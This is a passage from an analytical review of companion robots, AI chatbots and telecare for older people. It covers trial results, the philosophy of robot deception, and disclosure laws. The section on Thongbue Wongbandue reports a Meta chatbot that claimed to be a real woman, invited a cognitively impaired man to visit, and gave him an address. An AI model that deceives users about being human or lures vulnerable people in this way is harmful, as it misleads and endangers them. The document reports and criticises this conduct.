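| Loneliness (20 to 80) | 41.2 → 37.4 | 39.3 → 38.9 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Well-being (0 to 25) | 14.5 → 16.6 | 14.6 → 14.9 | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression (0 to 24) | 16.6 → 14.6 | 16.6 → 15.9 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Contacts with other people per month | 36.6 → 36.8 | 37.3 → 37.4 | 0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

Loneliness fell significantly more with the robot, but the difference was only 3.1 points, an effect size of roughly 0.28 and less than half of the 7 points that Murayama and Takase had planned the trial to detect. Within the robot group, the average score fell by only about 9 per cent. People who read that ElliQ reduces loneliness by 95 per cent might think that figure refers to a similar measure, the fall in the average score.

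The participants knew whether they had a robot, and those without one received no extra attention. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of having a kind person available at any hour. A phone line to the same operators might have worked as well. AI companions such as ElliQ reply without a human operator, so the trial is only indirect evidence about them.

Participants exchanged messages with the robot an average of 5.5 times a day. Counting methods surely differ, but it seems people can become less lonely with fewer than 30 interactions a day.

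When participants wrote about their experience in their own words at the end, the most common theme was reassurance and company. A 77-year-old woman whose husband had recently died found the daily conversations encouraging. A 90-year-old wrote that talking to BOCCO resembled talking to a person, which is less surprising given that people wrote the robot's answers. Of the 34 people with the robot, 26 were satisfied with the service.

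### Care dolls in South Korea

South Korean local governments have gone further than New York in giving talking companions to older people. The share of older people who live alone rose from 16 per cent in 2000 to 22.1 per cent in 2024, according to Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?*. One popular companion is Chorong-i, a soft doll with conversational software. The newspaper article *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들* (roughly, "Older people who depend on companion AI"; 구, 2026) reports that the doll first appeared in 2019 and is now in use in 124 local authorities.

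Older people interviewed for the Inquirer's article called their dolls "human" or "family", never machines. That is evidence of attachment, which may or may not involve harmful dependence. A widower can be devoted to a doll and still go to the senior centre every day. To show harm, a researcher would need evidence that he goes less often than he would without the doll.

The study *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026) is better evidence than the interviews because it had a comparison group. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of the same design, with 30 older people living alone who had an AI care robot and 30 who did not. Social isolation, loneliness and depression improved significantly more in the robot group. In interviews, users attributed this to feeling that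 someone was there, emotional companionship, getting back into a routine, and more confidence in their own abilities.

The last two explanations describe the opposite of learned dependency. If a doll's morning greeting gets a man out of bed and dressed, he practises caring for himself. But the interviews record only what users believed, and a test of daily activities would be needed to show that they did more for themselves.

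Other Korean results are less clear. The same review describes an analysis that sorted users of Hyodol, another care robot for older people, into three groups by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression fell in some groups, but not significantly. Officials in South Jeolla province reported much larger improvements with AI robot dogs, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Dogs Ease Loneliness*. The average depression score fell by 63 per cent, from 7.34 to 2.74, and 32 of the 33 people at risk of depression returned to the normal range. The share who said they took their medicine on time rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

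This 63 per cent is at least a reduction in the average score, but it compares the same people before and after, and many of them might have improved anyway, as in the Swedish reablement trial. Participants who want to keep a free robot also have a reason to give its suppliers positive answers.

### More contact with people or less

*Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* distinguishes loneliness, which is a feeling, from social isolation, which means having little contact with others. The distinction matters for talking robots because someone may feel less lonely because of the robot while seeing fewer people than before.

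WAMC interviewed two New Yorkers whom ElliQ seems to have affected in opposite ways. Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and lives in a senior housing complex, skipped bingo night to talk to ElliQ. She liked it more than the people she played with and had become less interested in going out. Rosemary Uzzo, who already had an active life, used ElliQ to find a Facebook group of other owners and was planning gatherings with them. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, a woman in Maryland also says she has met new people since she got her robot.

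Allison Marziliano, who researches loneliness in older adults, told WAMC that lonelier people are less inclined to talk to others. A robot might therefore do the most social harm to the lonely people the state's questions are meant to find. Uzzo had friends and was used to organising things, so the device gave her one more way to meet people. The robot gave Lipham, who disliked her surroundings, a pleasant reason to avoid them.

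In the ElliQ survey, 56 per cent of respondents agreed that the robot helped them connect with other people. Demaitre takes this as a sign that robots can bring people together instead of replacing human contact. The result is some evidence for that, but it can't show the net effect on human contact because the question did not cover visits or calls that users had given up.

The Tokyo trial measured contact directly by asking participants how often they met or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives. The monthly total barely changed in either group, which is encouraging for anyone who fears that a robot will quickly reduce human contact. However, the confidence interval includes a loss or gain of nearly eight contacts a month, about a fifth of the usual number, and four weeks is a short time for friendships to fade. The count may also have missed human contact in the form of messages that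 relatives sent through the robot.

Relatives and officials can also reduce contact. A son may phone his mother less once he knows that she has ElliQ to talk to, or a local office may cut its visits. People in a small British and Japanese study described in the scoping review worried that a companion robot would replace human contact. Olsen responds that the robots add to human help, and that he can't just "make somebody show up" at a lonely woman's house. He is right that for someone like Defrancesco, who can't leave home, the realistic alternative to ElliQ is often no company at all. But that argument doesn't apply to Lipham, who had a bingo game downstairs and a volunteer who came by to chat.

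### Who should speak first

As An found, many older people say they prefer a reactive assistant, which waits until the user speaks to it. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots* lists studies in which people found proactive robots intrusive, patronising, too talkative or a threat to their independence. Some ElliQ users were also surprised or annoyed when the robot kept proposing things.

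There is still a serious case for letting the robot start conversations. If lonely people are less inclined to start one, a device that waits to be spoken to may go unused by those who most need company. In the 2022 survey, users ranked questions about their well-being first and greetings second for giving them a sense of companionship, and ElliQ can offer both unprompted. Listening when they needed to talk ranked sixth. However, these users were volunteers who had chosen to keep a proactive robot, so their ranking is weak evidence about the people who returned theirs.

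People's stated preferences may also change with experience. Someone who has never had such a robot may expect constant interruptions but come to look forward to being asked how she slept, while someone who welcomes the idea may tire of the jokes within a week. A trial could have everyone live with each version for a month, in random order, and then choose one. It should also measure loneliness under each version, because people may not prefer the one that helps them more.

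Decisional autonomy depends most on whether the user can easily stop the prompts and whether the robot complies. An 83-year-old might want a greeting at breakfast and silence during her radio programme, or no jokes in the month after a funeral. If the software learns her preferences only from her responses, it may learn when she is most likely to say yes, much as PARO learns from being stroked. If she is lonely, she may say yes to almost anything at nine in the evening, so prompting her then would raise the number of interactions without showing that she wanted the robot to start them.

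Someone who has forgotten to take her pills can't ask for a reminder at that moment, so the device has to speak first to help her. She can still decide in advance which reminders she wants. An offer of company, such as an invitation to play trivia, can usually wait an hour without harm, so the designer can be more cautious about having the device speak first.

### When the companion goes away

Some older people have been sad when a companion robot left, and Schulz and Hanusa's findings about the student visits suggest that the loss could sometimes do more than sadden them. Elicati told Fry she wondered whether she "could have made it" through her months of grief without ElliQ. Losing the robot might feel to her like a second, smaller bereavement.

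A user could lose ElliQ for ordinary reasons. It needs electricity, a stable Wi-Fi connection and the company's software. In 2023 private buyers paid $250 and then $30 a month. New York pays for its residents, but a woman on a low income who had to take over the monthly payments at the 2023 price would need $360 a year. If her robot broke and the replacement didn't have its stored memories, the new one would have to ask for her cat's name again. When a user dies or no longer wants ElliQ, the company takes it back, resets it and sends it to someone else.

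The user may also lose practical help. Defrancesco feels safe when she wakes at night and sees ElliQ's light, and the robot called for help when Elicati fell. But Hoodline reports that ElliQ doesn't automatically call the emergency services, so someone who relies on it for safety needs another way to call for help even while ElliQ is working.

Staff in the Tokyo trial collected every robot after four weeks, so the trial could have measured how people felt once the robot was gone. But participants filled in the final questionnaire at pickup, and the trial collected no later data. The comparison group was then offered the robot for four weeks. This was fair to them but would have made a later comparison between the groups harder to interpret.

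An earlier trial of ElliQ itself had a better design for this purpose. *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults* registers a randomised trial with 54 participants, run by Baycrest, a Canadian health centre, with a partner in San Francisco. Participants had to be at least 70, live alone and use little technology. One group had ElliQ for eight weeks, then lived without it for another eight. The other group waited for the first eight weeks and then received the robot. Everyone was to complete the 20-question loneliness scale used in Tokyo at the start, in week 9 and in week 18.

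If people in the group that had ElliQ first were lonelier in week 18 than before they got the robot, losing it might have harmed them. The researchers could use the other group's eight-week wait to check how much scores change without the robot. Baycrest says the trial ran from March 2019 to July 2020, so the pandemic would have made the last participants' scores hard to interpret. The registry lists the trial as completed, but no results seem to have been published. They would still be useful, because more than one state is paying for the robot and all its users will eventually have to give it up or replace it.

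## Robots and chatbots mistaken for living beings or people

ElliQ's owners in New York probably know they are talking to a machine, since the state's programme excludes people with dementia. Many people who stroke PARO or a cheaper robot cat have dementia, and some of them believe the animal is alive. A chatbot with a human name and face can similarly mislead people into thinking they are writing to a person. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether such a mistake is bad for someone who is happier because of it.

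### What counts as deception

A machine can mislead people in three ways. It can make a false statement, seem to have feelings or abilities it lacks, or hide something it does. Danaher draws a similar distinction in *Robot Betrayal*, with examples such as a medical robot that misreports a patient's health to sell treatment, and a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. A robot cat that purrs as if it were contented misleads people in the second way.

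When a chatbot writes "I am a real woman," the claim could fit two of these descriptions. Danaher would probably group it with the purring cat, because it is about the machine itself. Counting it as a false statement is more useful here, because designers can forbid the sentence without otherwise changing the product, whereas a robot cat that doesn't look or sound like a cat is a different product.

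People also disagree about whether deception has to be deliberate. The philosophers Sorell and Draper say it does, and that a robot deceives only if it is designed to mislead people into thinking it is a real animal or human. On their view, PARO deceives nobody, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that a false belief is enough, even if nobody intended it. Their example is doll therapy, in which people with dementia look after an ordinary baby doll. The manufacturer meant the doll for children, yet some people try to feed it or give up their bed so it can sleep well.

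A manufacturer's good intentions do not help someone who has given her bed to a doll. But the Sharkeys' definition makes deception so common that calling something deceptive does not by itself show that anybody has done wrong. They accept this, and judge each case by its likely effects on individuals and society.

### The argument that false comfort is no benefit

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, take a harder line. Their argument against robot companions for older people has four steps:

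1. Robots can't love anyone or be a friend. At most they can imitate it.
2. People who feel loved by a robot are therefore mistaken about it, whether or not they are conscious of the belief.
3. Most people want to *be* loved, and not just to believe that they are.
4. Comfort that depends on the mistake leaves this wish unfulfilled, so it doesn't really improve the person's life.

The third step uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Most people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that fed them convincing experiences of a much better life, even though they would feel happier inside it. Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that giving older people robots to make them feel cared for harms them and treats them as objects to be managed, even when the aim is their happiness.

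The third step is convincing for love and friendship, but less so for fear or pain. A woman who stops trembling when she strokes a warm, purring object is really less frightened, whatever she believes about the object. The conclusion also goes further than the four steps support. Even if false comfort is no benefit, it might do no harm unless it replaces something better or leads the person to act on a mistaken belief.

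Sparrow and Sparrow expect care homes under financial pressure to replace staff with robots, which for some residents would mean losing their only regular conversation. They also point out that people can't get what they want from the world if they don't know what it is really like. Evidence can support or weaken these predictions.

### Playing along

The second step is the easiest to challenge, because people enjoy puppets and films without being fooled. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such technology to stage magic. On this view, the designer and the user create the illusion together, and the user may know that it is a trick. The Sharkeys agree that this describes people who know something about robots, but doubt that it describes people with cognitive impairments.

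Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people can enjoy a robot without any delusion, but they expect the pleasure to be slight and short-lived, like having an interesting view from the window. PARO's movements did lose much of their appeal within five weeks. But the volunteers in ElliQ's 2022 survey had kept the robot for months, presumably without taking it for a person, which suggests that some people can enjoy a machine for a long time without mistaking it for a living being.

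Danaher challenges the first two steps. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so we judge whether a friend cares about us by how the friend behaves. He argues that if a robot consistently behaved like a caring friend in every way, we should accept its care as genuine for ethical purposes, even though it is made of different material.

This defence hardly applies to the robots that older people actually have. Danaher requires the behaviour to be consistent and complete, and he says that painted eyes shouldn't convince anybody that a robot can see. A robot cat that purrs but never eats or leaves the table fails his test, though a person with dementia may not be able to check for the missing behaviour.

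Danaher is much stricter about what a machine hides. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's idea that close relationships carry duties of loyalty, and that betrayal destroys the reason for the closeness. A company that sells a robot as a friend invites the owner to expect loyalty from it. If the robot uses the owner's trust to collect information for someone else, that is worse than an ordinary breach of contract. Danaher suggests asking whose purposes a robot's friendly signals really serve. This objection applies even when the owner knows that the robot is a machine.

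### Lies that carers tell

Carers of people with dementia often have to choose between correcting a mistake, going along with it and lying. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People with Dementia*, describe a scale of responses from mild to serious. It starts with distracting someone or changing the subject, continues through accepting a false belief without comment, and ends with outright lies, which are justified only as a last resort against serious harm. In one of their examples, a man's wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he began telling her he was going shopping. She then expected him back soon and stayed calm.

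The writers reviewed mostly defend such lies when the lies protect the person's dignity and suit what the person can still understand. Few of these writers asked people with dementia for their views. Those who did found that people with dementia judged a lie by whether it was in the best interest of the person being lied to, but these respondents were judging lies in general, not one they were being told at the time.

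If the husband's lie is acceptable, it is hard to see why a purring robot cat should be forbidden. But the husband chose his words for one person at one moment and could drop them if they stopped working, while the cat's design affects everybody who picks it up, including people who weren't distressed. A carer can partly make up for this by watching how each person reacts. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care professionals described a similar approach. They often went along with a resident's belief that the robot was an animal, and cared more about the robot's effect on her well-being than about whether it deceived her.

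Carers can also avoid the question without lying. Persson, Thunman and colleagues (*Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, 2024) observed a Swedish care worker, Flora, showing a robot cat to a resident, Elisabeth, who asked whether it was alive. Flora didn't say. When Elisabeth asked if it peed indoors and then whether it was hungry, Flora told her that he doesn't pee inside and doesn't eat any food. Both answers were true, and Elisabeth went on stroking the cat and talking to it. But she may well have concluded that it was alive, so Flora's answers come close to accepting a false belief without comment.

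### How many people with dementia think a robot animal is alive

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often people mistake robots or chatbots for living beings or people. The largest set of reports comes from *The Usability and Impact of a Low-Cost Pet Robot for Older Adults*, which analysed 1,327 customer reviews of a robot cat. In 74 reviews the user knew that the cat was not alive and enjoyed it anyway, and in 70 the user treated it as a live animal, for example by trying to feed it.

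The counts don't show that about half of users are mistaken. At least 1,183 reviews appeared in neither count, and only about half of the reviews were about people with dementia or memory problems. Relatives wrote most of the reviews, and a relative is more likely to mention a mother who gives the cat water than one who just keeps it on her lap. One reviewer couldn't tell whether her mother believed the cat was real, and the family avoided bringing it up.

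Even if somebody measured the percentage of people with dementia who mistake robots for living beings, the figure might be misleading, because the same person could give different answers at different times. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia using robots and found that participants moved back and forth between knowing what the robot was and believing it was alive. They suggest that the illusion takes over when quick, automatic impressions outweigh slower reasoning. Simulated breathing, playful movements and a familiar animal shape encourage those impressions.

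Persson and colleagues spent about 100 hours in five Swedish dementia homes that used robot cats and dogs. They found that believing in the animal didn't determine whether a resident liked it:

| | Pleased or amused | Worried or offended |
|---|---|---|
| Treated it as alive | Viviane invited the cat to sleep in her bed | A woman feared that the meowing cat was hungry or in pain |
| Treated it as an object | Harry noticed that such cats can't move about, but found them "still great" | Dora discovered that the cat was a robot and asked, "why are you tricking me?" |

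The researchers chose these cases to illustrate types of reaction, so the table doesn't show how common each one is. But Harry's reaction counts against the claim that comfort always rests on a mistake. So does a small American study in which 12 people with mild to moderate dementia received robot cats at a day centre. According to The New Daily's *Dementia patients can make loving and therapeutic connections with robot cats* (2021), participants were told that their pet was a robot, and the cats still seemed to improve their mood. The article also says they believed the robots loved them. If so, telling them the cats were robots didn't correct the false belief that matters most to Sparrow and Sparrow.

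A false belief can itself do harm, as it did to the woman who worried about the meowing. Staff switched off the sound, and she then enjoyed stroking the cat. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* describes a man who wanted a cage and collar for his pet and grew frustrated because he felt he had to look after it. In the customer reviews, one woman cried for hours because she thought her cat had died, when someone had only turned it off. Only 20 reviews reported harm to the user, while 1,000 reported benefits, though people who give a pet as a present may notice benefits more readily than harm.

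People therefore don't need to believe a robot animal is alive to be comforted by it, and that belief sometimes causes distress that a soft toy would not. But the evidence doesn't show that most people who believe it are worse off. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* cites researchers who doubt that designers can prevent the mistake just by changing a robot's shape, and who want stronger evidence of harm before anyone tries.

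### A robot that acted happy and sad

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tested whether a robot's display of emotion misleads older people who don't have dementia. They recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages and analysed the results of 14, aged 61 to 90. Each person had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks with Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, which taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds.

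Ten of them had four sessions with an emotional version of Pepper and four with a neutral one, in varying order. The other four had only the neutral version. The emotional version spoke faster and at a higher pitch and made larger gestures when the topic was happy, and did the reverse when it was sad. A hidden experimenter told the robot when to continue, so Pepper seemed better at following a conversation than it was.

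The emotional behaviour made little difference. The ten people who rated both versions didn't score them significantly differently on any scale. They did see Pepper as more of a social being than the four who had met only the neutral version (*p* = 0.046). But the researchers compared the groups on 13 such scales. If the scales were independent and the emotions had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 per cent.

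Attachment to Pepper was mostly low to medium and didn't grow over the four weeks. Two of the 14 participants were highly attached from the first measurement to the last, and both had interacted with the emotional version. Four people said at the end that they would miss Pepper, including two whose attachment scores were low. The questionnaire may therefore fail to identify some people who would be sorry to lose a robot.

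In the final interviews, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had deceived people. Three said it had but found this acceptable, because otherwise the robot would have been too much like a machine. Two of them were the highly attached participants. Most of the others said they knew it was a machine, which supports the idea that people can play along.

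The interview has a weakness, because someone completely fooled by the robot would also have said no. The researchers tried to address this by measuring deception indirectly, asking how intelligent or sociable people thought Pepper was, but a person can find a robot sociable without believing that it has feelings. Van Maris, Zook and Dogramadzi later concluded in *A new perspective on robot ethics through investigating human–robot interactions* (2021) that there seemed to be no adequate tools for measuring these ethical effects.

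The study is mildly reassuring about healthy older people who meet a robot briefly for lessons. It can't show what happens when someone lives with a robot that asks how she slept. The researchers also left out two people who scored low on a memory and thinking test. That was reasonable for a study of healthy ageing, but those two may have been the most likely to be misled.

### Older people's views of humanlike machines

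Sparrow and Sparrow proposed testing their argument by bringing together a representative group of older people, letting them question both roboticists and critics, and asking whether they would choose robots over realistic alternatives, such as fewer hours with a human carer. Sparrow and Sparrow expected most people to say no. None of the studies here comes close to such a poll, but several asked older people what they thought.

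In a study described in 2022, University of Melbourne researchers interviewed 16 older people about ElliQ and robot pets. Some found it patronising for a machine to imitate love or care, while others saw some value in artificial empathy. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* reports objections from older people, relatives and professional carers to giving the robot Pepper a family member's voice. "If it's the son, then it's the son", said one older participant, who felt that using his voice would be deceptive. People who accept a robot that imitates affection may still object to it imitating someone they love.

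In a larger study from 2026, psychologist Yow Wei Quin of the Singapore University of Technology and Design and her team had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot built on a large language model. It appears as a cartoon of a friendly Singaporean woman and replies aloud in short, colloquial phrases. Afterwards the participants rated the chatbot and said how willing they would be to use one in daily life.

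People were more willing if they felt able to operate the chatbot, if it seemed authentic, and if talking to it felt like talking to a friend. Those who found it more human were less willing. Yow's explanation, in Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026), is that a chatbot can be good company without resembling a human, and users may not like one that poses as a person.

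That reading is sensible, but the headline overstates the result. According to a more detailed account on the Chinese technology site IT Home, the negative effect appeared after the researchers controlled for how close the conversation felt. Among people who felt equally close to the chatbot, those who found it more human were less keen on it. Making a chatbot more human could still increase its use if it also made people feel closer to the chatbot.

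In an invented example, one extra point of human-likeness directly lowers willingness by 0.3 points. It also raises closeness by one point, which raises willingness by 0.5 points. The total effect is an increase of 0.2 points. To measure the real total effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to versions that differ in human-likeness, but everyone in this study met the same cartoon woman.

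IT Home reports that standard measures, such as ease of use and health, explained 26 per cent of the differences in people's willingness to use a chatbot, and that human-likeness, authenticity and closeness explained another 27 per cent. How a chatbot comes across therefore seems to matter about as much as factors such as ease of use. But each participant had only one session, and people who say they would use a chatbot may not do so.

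The result doesn't settle the argument about deception either. "Authentic" here meant that the chatbot's responses felt genuine, and Sparrow and Sparrow object to a chatbot that seems sincere but has no feelings. These participants apparently disliked a chatbot pretending to be a person but welcomed one that seemed sincere. People in poorer health were also more willing to use the chatbot, mainly those who were less satisfied with life or had trouble concentrating. Trouble concentrating might also make it harder for people to remember that they are talking to a chatbot, though the study didn't test that.

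### The man who set out to meet a chatbot

In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook from New Jersey. A stroke years earlier had left him cognitively impaired, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. It repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to visit, and gave him an address in New York.

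In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and left to catch a train, although his wife tried to stop him. He fell in the dark near a car park in New Brunswick, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. His family then found the messages and gave them to Reuters. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people.

The chatbot plainly deceived Wongbandue by making false statements about what it was and where it lived. Neither Danaher's defence nor the comparison with stage magic covers those statements. The case also fits Sparrow and Sparrow's warning about people who don't know how the world really is, because Wongbandue wanted to meet a woman who didn't exist. The owner of a robot cat may believe for years that it is alive and do no more about it than put out milk, but the chatbot invited Wongbandue to visit.

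The case also shows that a written notice can fail. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the chatbot's name. Wongbandue may not have read these notices, or may have read them and believed the chatbot instead.

Reuters described one man, so the case can't show how often such things happen. Nobody knows how many people with impaired memory use these chatbots or how many have tried to meet one. The chatbot didn't directly cause his fall, and a man who gets lost near his home could have fallen on another outing. But the messages gave him the reason for this hurried journey at night, so he would probably not have been in that car park without them.

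The case shows that a general chatbot can reach a cognitively impaired person at home without any carer having chosen it, introduced it or watched how the person reacted. It does not apply directly to ElliQ or Ami Chat, because Meta created Billie for the general public, not as an aid for older people, and an assistant can keep someone company without claiming to be human or proposing to meet.

### What disclosure laws require

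New York, California and the European Union now require some chatbots to disclose that they are AI. New York's law covers "AI companions", which it defines by features such as remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. ElliQ appears to fit that definition. California's law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people.

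| | When a notice is required | When it must appear | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | For every user of an AI companion | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues | November 2025 |
| California | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | No set interval for adults; at least every three hours for users known to be minors | January 2026 |
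| European Union | Unless it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that this is AI | By the first interaction | August 2026 |

None of these rules applied when Wongbandue died. New York's law would have required little more than the notice he was already given at the beginning. The law's three-hour reminder is meant for long sessions. ElliQ's users mostly talk to it in short exchanges, so one notice a day would usually satisfy the law.

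The notice rules in California and the EU use an ordinary, sensible person as the standard, so a chatbot that fools almost nobody may need no notice, even if it fools a man with brain damage. The EU's Act partly corrects this. Its introductory text says that companies should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them. A separate article bans AI that exploits such vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban may protect people like Wongbandue better than any notice, though somebody would have to show that the system had exploited their impairment.

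These laws also do little about robot animals. The notices in New York and California are about whether the user is talking to a human, but Elisabeth had a different question about the cat.

### A notice for someone who can't remember it

No trials seem to have tested such notices with people who have dementia, so the evidence is indirect. Dora, the Swedish resident who felt tricked, had been told that her cat was a robot, according to a care worker's second-hand account to Persson and colleagues. The co-worker who gave her the cat said so at the start. After stroking it for a while, Dora noticed that its ears felt oddly like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet. The co-worker agreed that this might be a good idea. Dora then looked more closely, realised what it was and got upset.

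If the story is accurate, the notice had stopped working within minutes. Repeating it might have helped, but Dora was offended to discover that someone had played along. Giving a notice at the start and then pretending may be worse than being honest or pretending throughout, because the person has reason to feel foolish as well as misled. Frequent reminders could also hurt, because someone who has found comfort in a companion might learn several times a day, each time as if for the first time, that nobody is there.

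A notice can still help other people. A daughter who sees it on her father's phone learns that he has been writing to a chatbot and can talk to him about it. The chatbot's replies when he wonders whether it is real probably matter more to him than the notice. The notice rules in New York and California don't expressly forbid a chatbot to contradict its own notice, though a false claim to be human might break other consumer laws.

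If the chatbot had truthfully answered at that moment that it was a machine, Wongbandue wouldn't have needed to remember anything from the start of the conversation. He might have forgotten this answer too before he packed his suitcase, but there would have been no reason for the chatbot to give him an address.

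## Telecare, trackers and cameras

Telecare works mainly by informing somebody else, whereas prompting systems, walking aids and companion robots act on the older person directly. A typical system has a base unit on the telephone line, an alarm button that the person wears, and sensors for falls, smoke, gas, an empty bed or an opened front door. When the person presses the button or a sensor goes off, an operator at a monitoring centre speaks to her through the base unit or phones her. If she needs help, the operator calls a relative or the emergency services.

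Suppliers and governments promote this technology as a way to stay independent. *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?*, the protocol for an English trial, lists the common claims that it reduces the need for community care, prevents unnecessary hospital stays, and delays or prevents a move into a care home. All three claims are about where people live and which services they use. A woman could stay out of a care home for years and still go out less than she wants to, because her family now knows each time she opens the door.

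### Telecare for 2,600 people in England

The Department of Health set up the Whole System Demonstrator in 2006, with sites in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports on its telecare trial, which recruited 2,600 people with social care needs. The researchers randomly assigned whole general practices to telecare or usual care. Each person in the telecare group received a base unit, an alarm button and about four other devices. Some people in the usual-care group already had an alarm button or a smoke detector.

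| Over 12 months | Telecare | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Went into hospital | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Moved permanently into a care home | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Died | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| Average weeks with home care | 15.4 | 15.4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the difference in hospital stays became significant under one of two methods of adjustment. Telecare may have cut the share of people who went into hospital by up to 13 per cent or raised it by up to 3 per cent. This range excludes the 17.5 per cent change the researchers had planned to detect, but not a smaller benefit. The trial provides much weaker evidence about care homes, because only about 77 of the 2,426 people analysed moved into one.

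The equal number of weeks with home care is some reassurance that sensors will not replace visits. But Steventon and colleagues counted the weeks in which a person received any care, not the hours of care, so they would have missed visits that became shorter.

*The effect of telecare on the quality of life and psychological well-being* (Hirani, Beynon and colleagues, 2014) analysed questionnaires from 873 of the participants. The telecare group averaged 43.7 on a mental health scale and the usual-care group averaged 40.5. This small difference in favour of telecare was about as large after four months as after twelve. The groups did not differ significantly on the other five measures, though the difference in depression was close to significant.

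One of those five was anxiety, which is surprising because reassurance is a main reason for installing an alarm. Hirani and colleagues suggest that telecare may comfort people by assuring them that help will come, while also reminding them how frail they are. They also mention a concern that using the devices could make people lose abilities faster, but neither analysis measured what people could do unaided. The questionnaires left out people with cognitive impairment, whose families may have the strongest reasons to want monitoring.

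According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, care for each telecare participant cost £1,014 more per year, and each additional quality-adjusted life year, equivalent to one year in full health, cost £297,000. These figures imply that each participant gained about 0.0034 of such a year, or little more than a day. English health bodies usually pay no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year. Even with cheaper equipment and support, each one would have cost £161,000.

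These results came too late to influence the decision to launch a programme called 3millionlives. Digital Health's *Telecare “not magic bullet”* (2014) reports that a single paragraph of early findings had already been used in December 2011 to justify the launch.

### Full technology or basic alarms in dementia

ATTILA, a later English trial, recruited 495 people with dementia or similar memory problems, whose average age was 81. In *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021) report randomly assigning 248 of them to a full package of technology and 247 to a basic one. The basic package consisted of smoke and carbon monoxide detectors, an alarm button and a key safe, which lets helpers into the house. The full package could add reminders, fall detectors, door sensors, location trackers and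 other devices, depending on an assessment of the person's needs.

During the trial, 93 people with the full package and 107 with the basic one moved permanently into care. The hazard ratio was 0.76 (confidence interval 0.58 to 1.01), just short of statistical significance. The group with the full package had by chance started out slightly better at daily activities, and people who were worse at them moved into care much sooner. After adjustment for this, the hazard ratio was 0.84 (0.63 to 1.12).

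The trial's full report, *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* (Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues, 2021), estimates that over two years people spent an average of 597 days at home with the full package and 589 with the basic one. The interval around that eight-day difference runs from 26 days fewer to 42 days more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 55 days.

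The two packages differed less than their names suggest. Six months into the trial, people with the full package had about three devices each and the others had about two. ATTILA therefore compared slightly different amounts of technology, and can't show how either package compares with no technology.

Many of the devices also didn't match what the assessors had recommended. In *Assessment of need and practice for assistive technology and telecare*, Forsyth, Henderson and colleagues (2019) found that by 24 weeks, 53 per cent of the recommended devices were missing from people's homes, and nobody had recommended 62 per cent of the devices that were there. They also checked the assessments against a list of 14 areas, such as memory, mobility and what the person values. About 22 per cent covered two areas or fewer, typically in a one-line email.

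The second figure overstates the problem because it includes smoke detectors, key safes and other basic equipment that almost any home could use. Without these, it falls to 44 per cent, which is still a lot of equipment without a documented reason. Only four of the 888 devices installed over two years supported leisure.

### Why people moved into care

The groups differed more in why people moved into care than in when they moved. The table shows some of the researchers' ten categories.

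| Recorded reason | Full package | Basic package | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could no longer manage daily activities | 14 | 29 | 0.016 |
| Safety concern | 12 | 4 | 0.043 |
| Wandering | 5 | 13 | 0.054 |
| Falls | 13 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Carer's health | 9 | 3 | 0.08 |
| All reasons, including those not shown | 93 | 107 | |

Fewer people with the full package moved because they could no longer manage daily activities. Reminders and other devices may have helped them cope, or they may have started with more ability. The result isn't evidence that they kept their skills, because the researchers scored daily activities only at the start. For example, a man who took his pills only because a dispenser beeped would not have moved for missing them, even if he could no longer remember them on his own.

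The safety result is more worrying. Howard and colleagues suggest that a full package may make people more aware of dangers at home and so shorten the time they live independently. For example, a sensor might show a daughter that her father opens his front door at three in the morning. He may have done this for a year without harm, but she may now decide he can't live alone.

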